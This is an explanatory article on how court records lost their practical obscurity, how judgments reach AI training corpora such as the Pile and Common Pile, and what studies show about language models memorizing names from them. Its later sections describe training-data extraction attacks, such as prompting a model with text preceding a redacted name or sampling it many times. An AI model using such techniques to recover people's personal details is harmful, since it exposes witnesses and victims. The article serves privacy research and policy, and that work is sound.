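# Court Records in AI Training Data and the Loss of Practical Obscurity

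## What is practical obscurity, and how did court records have it?

Practical obscurity is the privacy that a public record keeps because finding it takes time, travel, money or prior knowledge. The term comes from United States law, and court records are the standard example. A court record is any document of a court case, including the judgment, the parties' filings, the exhibits, the transcripts, and the docket that lists them. For most of their history, anyone could see these documents on request, but few people did. Courts and publishers have since put many of them online, and they have entered the text that developers use to train language models, the programs behind AI chatbots. A chatbot's answer can now include a name from a record that was once kept in a courthouse basement.

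In an ordinary custody dispute, a mother might tell the court that the father hit her. Both parents are parties, so their names appear at the top of every document, even though she says she is a victim and he is accused of a crime for which no court has tried him. A neighbour who heard shouting might become a witness by signing an affidavit (a written statement under oath). The file also contains information about the child, who had no say in the dispute. Bailey and Burkell's *Revisiting the Open Court Principle in an Era of Online Publication* reports that family files in Canada regularly contain names, addresses, telephone numbers, dates of birth, details about the children and financial account statements. This information is open by default in a court file, although a bank or hospital that held it would have to protect it.

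In *Privacy and Court Records: An Empirical Study*, Ardia and Klinefelter (2015) searched for 140 types of sensitive information in a sample of 504 briefs and appendices that lawyers filed with the North Carolina Supreme Court between 1984 and 2000. The names of witnesses and crime victims were pervasive in every type of case. Otherwise, most documents contained few sensitive items, though a handful contained a great many, and death penalty cases had far more than any other type of case. These filings came from a state's highest court, so a trial court's custody files may well differ.

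### Why courts publish at all

Courts keep such files open because of a principle called open justice, or in Canada the open court principle. It allows the public to watch trials and to read courts' decisions and the material behind them. Its supporters trace it to Magna Carta. Blackstone, the eighteenth-century English jurist, took from that charter the idea that courts must be open to every subject and that every subject must be able to know the law. In common-law countries judgments are part of the law, so somebody has to publish them. Jeremy Bentham gave a second argument, that without publicity nothing checks a partial or corrupt judge. "Publicity is the very soul of justice," he wrote in 1827, in a passage that the Supreme Court of Canada relied on in 1982.

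Bentham argued for open courts so that the public could scrutinize judges. Bailey and Burkell object that courts later extended the principle to the personal details of everyone else involved in a case, which does little to keep judges honest. They are surely right about a neighbour's telephone number. The parties' names are a harder case, because a reader who suspects that a judge favoured a friend has to know who the parties were.

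The disagreement was mostly theoretical while court records were on paper. A Society of American Archivists glossary includes a description of court files as always public, yet so inaccessible that only "the determined and resourceful" could obtain them. To read the custody file, a stranger had to know that the case existed, find the right courthouse, go there during office hours and ask a clerk. That effort would deter an idle acquaintance but not a private detective. An essay published by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2013) makes the same point about data in general, that a competent and determined searcher always gets through and the effort deters everyone else.

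### The rap sheet case

The US Supreme Court adopted the phrase "practical obscurity" in 1989, in *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press*. A CBS News correspondent and the Reporters Committee, a press freedom organisation, had asked the FBI for the criminal histories of four members of one family. A Pennsylvania commission had identified the family's company as dominated by organised crime, and the company had allegedly won defence contracts through a corrupt congressman. They made the request under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone ask a federal agency for its records. The FBI held "rap sheets", summaries of a person's arrests, charges, convictions and imprisonments, on more than 24 million people. It released the rap sheets of three of the family members after they had died, but refused to release the fourth's. The Reporters Committee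 dates the lawsuit to 1979 in its own history of the dispute.

The journalists wanted only what was already "matters of public record". Arrests, convictions and sentences are public events, and a courthouse usually has a record of each. The Court of Appeals accepted this and called the privacy interest in such facts minimal at best. The Supreme Court reversed. In the opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, Justice Stevens reasoned that if the facts had been freely available, nobody would have needed the FBI's copy of them. The government had spent money to compile and index the files because the records were scattered. Stevens saw a "vast difference" between records that a diligent search of courthouses, county archives and police stations might turn up and "a computerized summary located in a single clearinghouse of information." On this view, a compilation can harm privacy more than its parts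 do together. The states seemed to agree, since 47 of them placed substantial restrictions on criminal-history summaries even though the individual events in them were public.

Stevens then found that disclosure would do little for the public interest that FOIA serves. The statute exists to show citizens what their government is doing, and a private person's rap sheet reveals almost nothing about that. Because the requester's identity does not count under FOIA, the FBI would have to give an employer, a landlord or a neighbour whatever it gave CBS. The Court therefore held categorically that disclosure is an unwarranted invasion of privacy when a third party asks for law enforcement records about a private citizen and the request seeks no official information about an agency. Justice Blackmun, joined by Justice Brennan, agreed with the result but distrusted so flat a rule. He gave the example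 of a candidate for Congress convicted of tax fraud five years earlier, whose record he thought could be disclosed without an unwarranted invasion of privacy.

People cite the decision for more than it held. The Court was interpreting one exemption in FOIA, and a footnote distinguishes that question from whether a person could sue for invasion of privacy or has a constitutional right to privacy. FOIA covers federal agencies, not courts, and the ruling did not close any courthouse files or stop anyone from copying and publishing them. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Reporters Committee Decided Broadly* (1989) celebrated the decision as a "strikingly broad victory", but that breadth applied only within FOIA.

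In 2009 the Supreme Court of New Jersey applied this reasoning to a case outside the original holding. A company had requested a county's land records in bulk for a searchable database. Although anyone could read those records at the clerk's office, the court ordered social security numbers removed before the records were released, and quoted the "vast difference" passage in support.

### Four factors

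Hartzog and Stutzman (2013) cite that New Jersey case in *The Case for Online Obscurity*. They thought the courts had a useful idea but no definition of it. They call practical obscurity the "older sibling" of online obscurity, but consider it a poor guide online because it depends on distance and physical effort. On their definition, information is obscure online if it lacks one or more of four things people need to discover or understand it. Search visibility means that a search will find it, though a search box on one site counts for much less than Google. Unprotected access means that no password, privacy setting or similar barrier blocks it. Identification means that something ties the content to a particular person. Clarity means that an outsider can make sense of it. The more of these are present, the less obscure the information. Hartzog and Stutzman set no fixed weights, though they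 would count search heavily.

They wrote mainly about social media and websites, but the factors fit court records well enough:

| | Paper file at the courthouse | Online docket behind a login or fee | Judgment in a search engine's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search visibility | Clerk's index only, usually by party or case number | The court's own site | The whole web |
| Unprotected access | Open, but in person and in office hours | Open to those who register, pay or qualify | Open to everyone |
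| Identification | Full names | Full names of the parties | Full names, unless the court removed them |
| Clarity | High for anyone who reads the file | Low: terse entries that point to documents | High: the judge tells the story in prose |

The paper file has little obscurity on the last two rows, because it gives everyone's full name and a complete account of what happened. All its obscurity came from the first two. Nobody had designed those barriers to protect privacy, and they disappeared when the technology changed. Witnesses lost the most, because a clerk's index lists cases by party, so a stranger who knew only the neighbour's name could not find the custody file. Full-text search makes the neighbour as easy to find as the parents.

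### What going online removed

Ardia makes this argument in *Privacy and Court Records*, whose subtitle refers to "the loss of practical obscurity". Until recently, Ardia writes, people regarded the harm from open court records as insignificant because the files were so hard to search and obtain. Electronic systems erode the physical and temporal barriers to access. Still, he criticises courts that have begun to exclude whole categories of cases and documents from public view. In his reading, the First Amendment gives the public a qualified right of access to every record that is material to a court's decision, and a judge may restrict access only after weighing the interests in the particular case. He prefers that lawyers and litigants leave sensitive details out of their filings unless the case needs them. He would also allow administrators to limit electronic access to the most sensitive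 material, provided the paper records remain available at the courthouse, which would preserve some of the old difficulty of access.

Courts have not settled how much public access the Constitution requires. According to the summary of a companion article, on the same page as *Privacy and Court Records*, the US Supreme Court has recognised a right of access to criminal trials and pre-trial proceedings but has never decided whether one exists for civil proceedings or court records. Lower courts have gone further. For example, the federal appeals court for Virginia and nearby states recognises a right to see new civil complaints and docket sheets.

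In *Courthouse News Service v. Jacqueline Smith* (2025), the same court, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit, also approved friction of the kind Ardia describes. Virginia lets lawyers with a subscription read civil filings remotely, while everyone else must use a terminal at the courthouse. A news service sued for equal treatment and lost on that point. The majority relied on evidence about bots, or automated programs. On one of Virginia's public systems, bots had entered every possible case number in sequence. On another, which confirms dates of birth without displaying them, they had tried one year after another until they found the right one. When administrators capped the number of searches, the bots slowed to just under the cap. The news service replied that nobody had shown a bad purpose behind the searches, and that the evidence concerned databases other than the one at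 issue. Both points are fair, but the majority thought a plausible threat was enough.

Practical obscurity depends less on why someone obtains court records than on how. Someone who travels to a courthouse is looking for a particular file, and the trip deters people with no strong reason to look. A bot copies every file, including those no person would ever have requested.

Reporters have objected to the idea of practical obscurity. According to an opinion piece at Courthouse News Service, the plaintiff in the Virginia case, early guidelines for electronic records provided that public access should not depend on whether a person reads at the courthouse or from home. Clerks and judges who wanted to restrict what had been open then made "practical obscurity" their slogan, the piece says. Courthouse News Service and a newspaper publisher filed a new suit over Virginia's rules in December 2025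 (Courthouse News Service, *News publishers urge judge to keep challenge of Virginia digital court record restrictions alive*), and a federal judge has refused to dismiss it (Virginia Lawyers Weekly, *Court officials fail to dismiss lawsuit over access to civil court records*).

### Bans, seals and anonymized judgments

Friction protects everyone a little. Courts also have stronger tools for particular people, and the three main ones leave the name in different places.

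A publication ban is a statute or court order that forbids publishing a name or an identifying detail. It is also called a suppression order, anonymity order or reporting restriction. If the judge in the custody case bans publication of the child's name, the name stays in the file and people in the courtroom may hear it, but they may not publish it. Whether a publication ban can bind an AI company is a separate question.

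Sealing closes the whole document, so if the judge seals a psychologist's report on the child, the public cannot read any of it. American courts are supposed to do this rarely. Engstrom's *Rules Suggestion 26-CV-24*, a proposal for the federal rules of procedure, collects appeal rulings that require "the most compelling reasons" and specific findings about the harm. Courts seem to be less strict in practice. Ardia, introducing a later article in the UNC Center for Media Law and Policy's *Sealed Justice* (2026), describes sealing as extensive and increasing.

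Anyone can read an anonymized judgment, but the court removes or replaces names and identifying details before publishing it. For example, parents might appear as initials and a neighbour as "a witness". The original file still has the names. Someone may still be able to identify the people from the remaining text, which is called re-identification. It is also called jigsaw identification when the reader combines details that wouldn't identify anyone on their own.

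### Models, corpora and memory

A language model is a program that has learned from text which words are likely to come next. Its developers train it on a very large collection of text, called a training corpus, much of which comes from the web. They give the model a passage, let it predict the next word, and adjust its parameters, the billions of numbers that make up the model, so that the right word becomes slightly more probable. They repeat this with passages throughout the corpus. The finished model writes by predicting one word after another.

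Unlike an archive, a model can reproduce some passages from its training data but not most of them. Memorization means that a model's parameters store specific training content that someone can later recover, and extraction means prompting the model to output that content. Whether a model memorizes a name from a judgment depends on factors that researchers can measure, such as how often the name appeared in the training data.

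Many chatbots also use retrieval, which means they look up documents when a user asks a question and compose an answer from them. Users may not be able to tell a retrieved answer from a memorized one, but the difference matters when someone wants a name removed. Suppose the custody judgment first went online with the neighbour's name in it, and the court later replaced it with an anonymized version. A system that relies on retrieval will use the new text once its index updates, but a model that memorized the old text can still reveal the name until the developer alters or replaces the model or filters its output.

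## How do court records reach training corpora, and whom do they name?

Court text gets into a training corpus by two routes. A web crawler, a program that follows links and saves the pages it finds, may collect a page that contains a judgment, or a corpus builder may download a whole legal database. Several parties have usually handled the text since it left the court.

### One order, several copies

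The Supreme Court of North Carolina's *Lexisnexis Risk Data Management, Inc. v. North Carolina Administrative Office* (2014) is a convenient record to trace because it is short and reveals nothing private. The order let a group of news organisations file a brief supporting a data company that was suing the state's court administration. The court kept the original, and publishers printed the order in two series of law reports, one for the state and one for the region. The Caselaw Access Project, a collection of almost 40 million digitised pages of American court decisions, has it as a data file with separate fields for the parties, date, docket number and court. The parties field contains the full names of two officials. The order also appears on at least one free legal website, and none of these five copies, counting the original, was made to train AI.

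*The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester et al., 2025) describes an eight-terabyte collection of text that is openly licensed or in the public domain. It includes 6.7 million court cases from the Caselaw Access Project and CourtListener, a free legal database. Before training models on the collection, Kandpal and colleagues ran the court text through several filters. One removes very short documents, and another replaces text that looks like an email address, telephone number or IP address with a placeholder. The latter does not cover names, so a witness's name would stay in a judgment even after the witness's telephone number was removed.

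They then removed duplicates across the whole collection. Two documents count as duplicates if they share more than 90% of their 20-grams, which are runs of 20 consecutive words. This works well on identical copies but can miss anonymized versions. Suppose a court replaces a witness's surname with an initial in a judgment of 3,000 words. Each replacement changes up to 20 of the roughly 2,980 runs. If the surname appears ten times, the original and anonymized versions still share about 93% of their runs, and the filter discards one of them. If it appears twenty times, they may share only about 87%, and both versions stay. A filter of this type processes documents in sequence and drops any that match an earlier one, so it keeps whichever version came first, whether or not it is anonymized.

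Deduplication also doesn't remove texts that tell the same story in different words, such as a news report or the judgment on appeal, and a name can survive in all of them. Developers also often train a model on their preferred sources more than once. When Kandpal and colleagues trained the first model on their collection, they used the court decisions once, but Wikipedia, openly licensed news and other openly licensed web pages six times. They trained a second model for longer, using the entire mixture about twice. A witness named by an openly licensed news site could therefore appear more often in training than one named only in the judgment, and repetition makes memorization more likely.

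### Judgments and filings

CourtListener belongs to Free Law Project, an American nonprofit that collects legal documents and gives them away. CourtListener's sources range from the US Supreme Court and state supreme courts to federal trial and bankruptcy courts, according to *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* (Baack, Biderman and colleagues, 2025). Anyone can download the raw data in bulk. An older Free Law Project page describes gathering new opinions from more than 200 courts every day and gives a total of four million. Free Law Project now puts the total at over ten million.

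Free Law Project also runs the RECAP Archive, which holds filings. The federal courts sell online access to their dockets and documents through PACER. Free Law Project's browser extension adds whatever its users buy from PACER to the archive, where anyone can get it free. Lawyers can also have the courts copy their case notices to a Free Law Project address, which adds their cases and filings automatically. Free Law Project announced in *We Have All Free PACER* (2017) that it had scraped the orders and opinions that PACER offers without charge.

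Free Law Project's *Our 2025 Director's Letter* reports that the archive holds almost half a billion federal records. Most are docket entries, but the archive also has tens of millions of documents. Users can set an alert for a person's name appearing in new filings, so a stranger no longer needs to know that a case exists to find it.

The archive has so far covered federal courts, and American custody disputes are mostly heard in state courts, so it would not normally contain a file like the one with the neighbour's affidavit. Free Law Project planned to begin adding state court records in 2026. It will also digitise millions of pages of opinions from 2018 onwards to fill a gap in its judgments, according to Legaltech News' *Free Law Project Announces Initiative to Add Digitized Scans of Case Law* (2026).

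Corpus builders have taken more from judgments than from filings. In *The Pile*, Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2021) describe an 825 GiB training corpus with 22 parts, including FreeLaw, which comes from CourtListener's bulk downloads. They could have included dockets and information about judges, but they chose opinions because so many were available as full text. They did not give privacy as a reason. FreeLaw is 51 GiB, and its average document is about 15 KiB, so it holds roughly 3.6 million opinions. The training plan used FreeLaw one and a half times for each pass through the whole corpus, which made court opinions about 6% of the training text. In the Common Pile's first model, the share was just under 2%.

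Specialised legal corpora are larger. The *Pile of Law* (2022) contains 256 GB of text, including contracts, congressional hearings and Reddit threads in which people ask for legal advice. *MultiLegalPile*, which Niklaus and colleagues released in 2023, contains 689 GB of case law, legislation and other legal texts in 24 languages from 17 jurisdictions.

General web crawls are the hardest to describe because they have no separate section for courts. Common Crawl, a nonprofit, has saved copies of web pages since 2008, and a filtered selection of them is the largest part of the Pile. A crawl can include any judgment, filing or news report that was on an open page when the crawler visited.

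| Collection | Size | Court records in it |
|---|---|---|
| CourtListener | Over 10 million opinions | Judgments, and recordings of oral arguments |
| RECAP Archive | Almost half a billion records | Federal dockets and filings |
| Caselaw Access Project | Almost 40 million pages | Judgments |
| FreeLaw, in the Pile (2021) | 51 GiB | Judgments |
| MultiLegalPile (2023) | 689 GB in total | Case law among other legal texts |
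| Court part of the Common Pile (2025) | 77 GB after filtering | Judgments |
| Common Crawl (since 2008) | Court share unknown | Whatever was on open pages |

### Closed models

All of this evidence comes from people who publish their corpora. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) reports that companies selling access to models often do not disclose their training data, so for most commercial chatbots we can only infer that it included court records. That inference is fairly safe, because American judgments are free, plentiful and well written, and Gao and colleagues noted that most large models of the time took most or all of their text from Common Crawl. But an outsider cannot infer which judgments a company used, in which version, or what its filters removed. A chatbot's correct answer about a case does not prove that its model was trained on the court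 record, since the model may have learned about the case from a newspaper, or the chatbot may have looked it up.

Copyright disputes could make court text more attractive. Kandpal and colleagues wanted to show that developers can train a good model without using authors' work against their will or without their agreement. US federal judgments easily meet that standard because works that federal employees write as part of their duties are in the public domain. KL3M, another corpus with strict licensing rules, consists almost entirely of government documents. But a licence check only concerns who wrote a text. It gives a corpus builder no reason to leave out a witness, who has not agreed to anything either.

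### Whom the records name

The North Carolina study is the most detailed account of what American filings reveal. Ardia and Klinefelter received $43,000 from a law and technology centre at Berkeley and from Microsoft for a team to read and code the documents. They divided the filings into groups and drew a random sample from each. They sorted 140 types of sensitive information into 13 categories, seven of which appeared much more often than the rest: location, identity, criminal proceedings, civil proceedings, health, assets and financial information. Criminal cases contained disproportionately more sensitive information than civil or juvenile cases.

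Ardia and Klinefelter also found that briefs and their appendices contained sensitive information about equally often, although privacy advocates had tended to assume that the appendices would be worse. Dropping the attachments would therefore not make a collection of filings safe. The researchers found no overall trend across the 17 years of the sample, which gives little support to the idea that old filings are harmless or that lawyers had grown more careful.

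These counts do not apply directly to the Pile or the Common Pile, which contain judgments, because judges leave out much of what lawyers write. Bank details are probably left out more often than names, since a judge explaining why a conviction stands usually has to say who did what to whom. Ardia and Klinefelter took no position on what courts or archivists should remove. Downing (2014), in *UNC Law Library's Redaction of its Digitized Collection*, examined how one university library had redacted its own digitised briefs from the same court, and observed that libraries had no clear guidance on how to proceed.

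Federal court rules have for years required anyone who files a document to remove social security and taxpayer numbers, birthdates, financial account numbers and the names of minors, and in criminal cases home addresses. The Federal Judicial Center's *Unredacted Personally Identifiable Information in Federal Court PACER Documents* (2026) sets out these rules, which do not list the names of adult witnesses or victims. A committee of federal judges has separately encouraged courts to leave private parties' names out of opinions in social security and immigration cases. In December 2022 the committee asked the Center, the federal courts' research agency, to measure how often the forbidden details remain in PACER documents. It was particularly interested in filings by people without lawyers and by guardians ad litem, whom courts appoint to represent a child's interests.

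The audit by Hong and colleagues comes closest to a count for general web crawls, though it did not look specifically at court records. They examined DataComp CommonPool, a dataset of 12.8 billion images and captions drawn from Common Crawl snapshots from 2014 to 2022. In April 2025 they downloaded a random thousandth of it, or 12.8 million samples. Software flagged possible names in about 1.3 million captions and in the text inside about 3.3 million images. Many of these detections were false, so the researchers checked particular kinds of document by eye.

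These included credit cards, passports, driver's licences and birth certificates, some of them children's. A search for résumés returned 3,770 samples, of which 168 were résumés of people the researchers could match to a public profile or a news report. From this, Hong and colleagues estimate that the full dataset contains at least 136,000 such images. Some of the résumés disclosed a criminal record, and some gave details about other people, such as referees or the birthdates of the applicant's children. One photograph showed an unconscious child in a hospital bed, with the child's full name and condition in the caption. The dataset's builders had taken precautions, including using software to blur faces, but the software missed an estimated 100 million faces. A text corpus has different contents and filters, so these figures can't tell us how many witnesses or victims it names. They do show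 that personal documents can end up in a crawled dataset even when its builders take precautions.

### Copies that stay as they were

A judge may seal a court file years after it became public, or correct a judgment that named someone by mistake. Many places also allow expungement, which erases an arrest or conviction from a person's official record. The clerk can then change the court's own copy and take the old one off the website, but has no list of everyone who copied it. The printed volumes stay in libraries, and the databases keep the old text until someone fetches the record again or asks for a change. Common Crawl obeys robots.txt, a file that lists what crawlers should skip on a website. A court can use one to keep its website out of future snapshots, but this doesn't remove pages from existing ones.

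CommonPool gives some idea of how quickly a dataset stops matching its sources. It is a table of image addresses and captions, and every image could be downloaded when its builders assembled it in March 2023. Two years later, 21.4% of the links in the audit's sample failed, but the table still contained all the captions, including any names in them. Not every failure means that somebody removed the picture. About a third of the failures were dead or broken links, and in nearly a fifth the server refused access, sometimes only because it had detected an automated program. Where a picture was gone, its caption remained in a dataset that people had downloaded more than two million times.

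Asking the dataset's builders for help may not work. Someone who found their own medical records through LAION-5B, an earlier dataset of the same kind, asked for their removal, and one of its creators replied that the website hosting the images was responsible. The creators did withdraw LAION-5B in December 2023, after a researcher found child sexual abuse material in it. In August 2024 they released a version without the links to such material that they had detected. Builders can therefore correct a dataset for future users, but they can't change the copies that earlier users already have.

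The Common Pile contains text collected in late 2024. If a court removed a witness's name from a judgment in 2025, that version of the corpus still contains the name, and so does the training data of any model trained on it today. A later version would include the change only if the operators of the database that supplied the judgment had obtained a new copy from the court.

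## When does a model memorize a name from a judgment?

A model may never repeat a name that appears in its training data. Most judgments appear in training only once or twice, which is usually too few times for anyone to recover a name from the model. Memorization depends on how often the name appears, how late in training it appears, and how large the corpus and the model are. Someone's ability to extract the name then depends largely on how much of the judgment's text they already have.

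### Two ways to measure extraction

*Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII* (Nazare, Profico and colleagues, 2026) traces this research to Carlini and colleagues, who in 2021 gave GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, the openings of passages from its training data. GPT-2 continued some of them word for word, including personal information. Carlini and colleagues later found that memorization increases with model size and with the number of copies of a passage in the training data, and that a prompt taken from the original text makes extraction much more likely.

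To test for verbatim extraction, a researcher splits a passage from the training data in two, prompts the model with the first part and checks whether the output matches the second part exactly. The output consists of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and in the usual test the model outputs the most probable token at every step. Carlini and colleagues required 50 matching tokens.

*Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) shows that a model that fails to reproduce a passage in one test may still have memorized it. Chatbots usually pick at random among the likelier tokens, so the same prompt can produce a different answer each time. In one example, a research model called Pythia reproduced 36 tokens correctly but ranked the correct 37th token second. It chose the top-ranked token instead, and the rest of the output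 diverged from the original. With random picks, the model had a 16.2% chance of producing the whole passage, or about one in six.

Hayes and colleagues therefore proposed probabilistic extraction, which measures how many queries someone would need. Suppose that one query produces the neighbour's name from the custody file with probability q. It fails with probability 1 − q, and n independent queries all fail with probability (1 − q)^n. The name therefore appears at least once with probability

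1 − (1 − q)^n.

If q, the chance that a single query produces the name, is 0.01, it takes 69 queries to have an even chance of seeing the name and 299 to have a 95% chance. If q is 0.001, the numbers rise to 693 and 2,995. Researchers don't have to send all these queries, because they can calculate q from the probabilities the model assigns to each token. Hayes and colleagues compared the calculation with 1,000 actual outputs for each of 250 passages, and the two agreed.

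Sending 693 queries with a simple program is much easier than going to a courthouse. But the formula gives the chance that the name appears, not the chance that the user recognises it. Someone who wants a credit card number can test each candidate, whereas 693 answers about a witness may include hundreds of wrong names that look as plausible as the right one, and some of them will belong to real people. The formula also applies when many users each ask once. At q = 0.001, if a million people asked the same question, about a thousand would get the name.

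### Memory or a good guess

Memorization of names is hard to test because names are short. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, puts the field's usual minimum for an extraction claim at 50 tokens, or about 37 words. A capable model can produce a shorter match without having memorized it, because the phrase is common or the prompt makes it predictable. Most names have two or three words, and judgments contain many clues to them. The case title usually contains a surname, which relatives often share. If a prompt mentions the father's surname and the model gives the same one to the child, it may only have inferred the name from the prompt.

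A fair test of memorization compares the model's success on text from its training data with its success on similar text that it cannot have memorized. *Extractable Memorization from First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test on OLMo 2, a model with a public training corpus. The test used 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries that predate the end of the training data and 5,000 from entries dated 2024, after the data ends. The model correctly produced the next ten tokens for 7.54% of the older passages. It also did so for 1.84% of the newer ones, which are false positives, so about a quarter of the apparent extractions could be guesswork. With 50 tokens, success on the older passages dropped to 0.74%, but the false positives almost disappeared. The experiment did not test names, but most names are shorter than ten tokens, so a correct name alone is even weaker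 evidence of memorization than a correct ten-token continuation.

Cooper and colleagues also distinguish what a model has memorized from what anyone could realistically extract. They found evidence that a Llama model had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3% of the text was likely to come out word for word within 100,000 queries. The least probable passages would take about 3 × 10^21 queries to extract, which at a thousand queries per second is nearly seven times the age of the universe. Someone typing questions is unlikely to extract a witness's name that is memorized this weakly.

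### European court cases in known doses

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) compared models trained with and without a set of test texts. They trained one set of models on filtered web pages from Common Crawl, after removing documents that matched the test texts, and a second set on the same corpus with the test texts added. They randomly assigned each text to be added 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, with fewer of these levels for the smaller collections. The models had 1 or 8 billion parameters, and their corpora had 100 or 500 billion tokens. Together, the added copies made up only 0.08% of the smaller corpus.

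In studies of finished models, a sentence that the model repeats may have been frequent in the corpus, or it may just be easy to predict. Hubble avoids this problem by randomly choosing how many copies of each sentence to include. This spreads the easy sentences evenly across the copy counts, so a difference between sentences with 0 copies and sentences with 16 must come from the copies.

The added texts included book passages, exam questions, chat logs, biographies and the opening sentences of judgments from the European Court of Human Rights. These sentences introduce the person who brought the case. Wei and colleagues at one point call these people defendants, but they are applicants, who claim that the defendant, a state, violated their rights.

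For each court case, the researchers gave the model the text leading up to an identifying detail and checked whether it produced that detail. They counted an answer as correct if it began with the detail or, in a second version of the test, if it contained the detail anywhere. When the training data included 16 copies of a text, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens was right nearly every time.

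The researchers could test the court cases only by prompting the model with the text just before an identifying detail. Annotators had marked these details in the records, but the marks were too ambiguous for direct questions. A date, for example, might be a birthday or the day of an arrest. The near-perfect result therefore applies to someone who already has the text just before the missing detail.

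This attack can be useful when a judgment is anonymized after a model has trained on it, because the new version gives everyone the text around the missing names. Otherwise, anyone with that text would normally have the names as well. Wei and colleagues did not test the attack on judgments anonymized after training, and the replacements for the names would make the prompt differ somewhat from the training text.

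To see how much a questioner needs to know, researchers used biographies of invented people, each with a nationality, birthplace, birth date, university, occupation, email address and identification number. The prompts contained most of the biography, only the name and nationality, or only the name. Success was close to 100% at 16 copies with the fullest prompts and fell sharply with the name alone.

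Recall also varied by type of detail. The model could produce email addresses with high accuracy from every kind of prompt. It could complete an identification number when given the full preceding text, but not when given only the name. When the prompt gave only a name and nationality, the model picked the right occupation from a list less than half the time, even after training on many copies of the biography. A model could therefore retain one fact about a witness from a judgment but not another from the same page. Some correct answers did not come from memorization, since models that had never been trained on the biographies could often guess a nationality from a name.

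Someone curious about a case may know what happened and want to find out who was involved. The closest test in Hubble used chat logs by people with made-up usernames. Given a username and ten descriptions, the models did little better than chance at choosing the matching description. Given a description and ten usernames, the best model chose correctly 34% of the time for chats with 64 copies, compared with 10% by chance. Chat logs are very different from judgments, but the result suggests that a test that starts from the name can miss part of what a model has memorized. Wei and colleagues describe all their results as lower bounds.

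### Copies, corpus size and order

A model's probabilities can show that a text was in its training data even if nobody manages to extract the text. Wei and colleagues used this to measure the effect of repetition, testing how well four existing methods could tell the invented biographies in the corpus from those left out. A score of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect. These are the best scores for the models trained on 500 billion tokens:

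| Copies in the corpus | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| 8 billion parameters | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The models memorized almost nothing from a single copy, which is reassuring for a neighbour whose name appears in one judgment on one website. The larger of the two models needed fewer copies than the smaller one. Larger models also memorized more of the court cases and other texts from the same number of copies. Commercial models are generally much larger than either of the two.

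Models memorize less of a given text when the training corpus is larger. Wei and colleagues put the same number of copies of the same texts into corpora of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens, and the models trained on the larger corpus memorized less on nearly every test. They call this dilution and recommend it to developers. In their account, memorization depends on how frequent a text is relative to the rest of the corpus.

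Llama 3, a commercial model, was trained on 15 trillion tokens. If only relative frequency mattered, 16 copies in 100 billion tokens would correspond to 2,400 copies in that corpus. Few judgments can have that many. This is only a rough guide, because a model trained on a larger corpus would also be larger and would memorize from fewer copies. The estimate also assumes that the additional text doesn't mention the case. That is a safe assumption for an obscure custody dispute, but for a notorious murder, more web pages mean more copies of the victim's name.

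Memorization also depends on when a text appears in training. Wei and colleagues trained six of the smaller models with the test texts confined to one part of training. The finished model had not memorized texts added only during the first quarter, but when the texts were added only during the last quarter, it memorized more than a model trained on them throughout. Checks during training showed that memorization rose while copies were being added and faded once they stopped.

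A developer could therefore put court records early in training, with little drawback, so that the model is less likely to memorize the names in them. This would help most with names that appear nowhere else in the training data. If a newspaper article containing the same name appears in the last week of training, the model is trained on the name again when it is most likely to memorize it. A developer who values judgments as good prose, and saves the best text for the end, would make memorization more likely.

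### The same story in different words

Hubble's court cases went into the corpus as identical copies, which deduplication removes. A developer who deduplicates well would reduce 16 copies of a judgment to one, though they would still repeat it if they trained on the collection several times. The near-100% result may also be a warning for careful developers, because retellings of the case, such as news reports, survive deduplication.

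Wei and colleagues ran a similar test with the invented biographies. They had a language model rewrite each biography as many times as its dose required, checked that every version kept all the facts, and trained new models on the rewritten versions. With the rest of the biography in the prompt, the larger model chose the missing fact correctly 89% of the time, compared with 100% after training on identical copies. But when the prompt gave only the name, the larger model answered more accurately at high doses after training on varied versions than on identical ones.

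Their explanation is that a model trained on identical copies learns a fixed string of words, while one trained on varied versions learns facts about a person that it can use in a new sentence. If that is right, news coverage may be a more serious source of recall than the judgment itself, because most users ask about people in their own words. But this applies a result about invented people to real ones, and the rewritten biographies were short and repeated every fact, whereas journalists leave things out, make mistakes and often withhold victims' names.

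The effect also had limits. The smaller model could not produce the facts when it had to write them out, and neither model learned to answer the original exam questions from rewritten versions. Still, rewriting changes a name less than it changes the wording of most other facts, because every article that gives the name spells it more or less the same way.

The first model trained on the Common Pile was trained on court decisions once and on openly licensed news six times. A witness named in one judgment and three of those news articles would therefore come up 19 times during training. Because the corpus is larger than Hubble's smaller one, 19 appearances would make memorization less likely than the same number would in Hubble.

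### Contact details, and prompts that give them away

Studies of finished models have mostly looked for email addresses and phone numbers, which software can find and check more easily than names. Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026), in *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, tested the Pythia models, which were trained on the Pile, including its court opinions. They checked 483 email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses from the corpus by hand, then prompted each model with up to 80 tokens of the text before each one. The largest model they tested, with 6.9 billion parameters, reproduced 13.6% exactly, and the smallest reproduced 2.7%. The models reproduced email addresses most often, at almost 20% for the largest model, and phone numbers less than 5% of the time. The sample came from several kinds of source, so 13.6% is not a rate for the Pile as a whole.

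An email address often contains its owner's name, and the name often appears right before it. In *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) suspected that much of what earlier studies called memorization was guesswork from such clues. They scored each prompt by how much of the answer it contained and tested three multilingual models in 32 languages. Their largest model, with 13 billion parameters, completed about 1% of email addresses and 0.2% of phone numbers. In the successful email tests, the longest matching stretch between prompt and answer covered 90% of the address on average. When they excluded prompts that contained half or more of the answer, success fell almost to zero in every language. Many of the correct phone numbers followed a fax number that differed by a digit or two.

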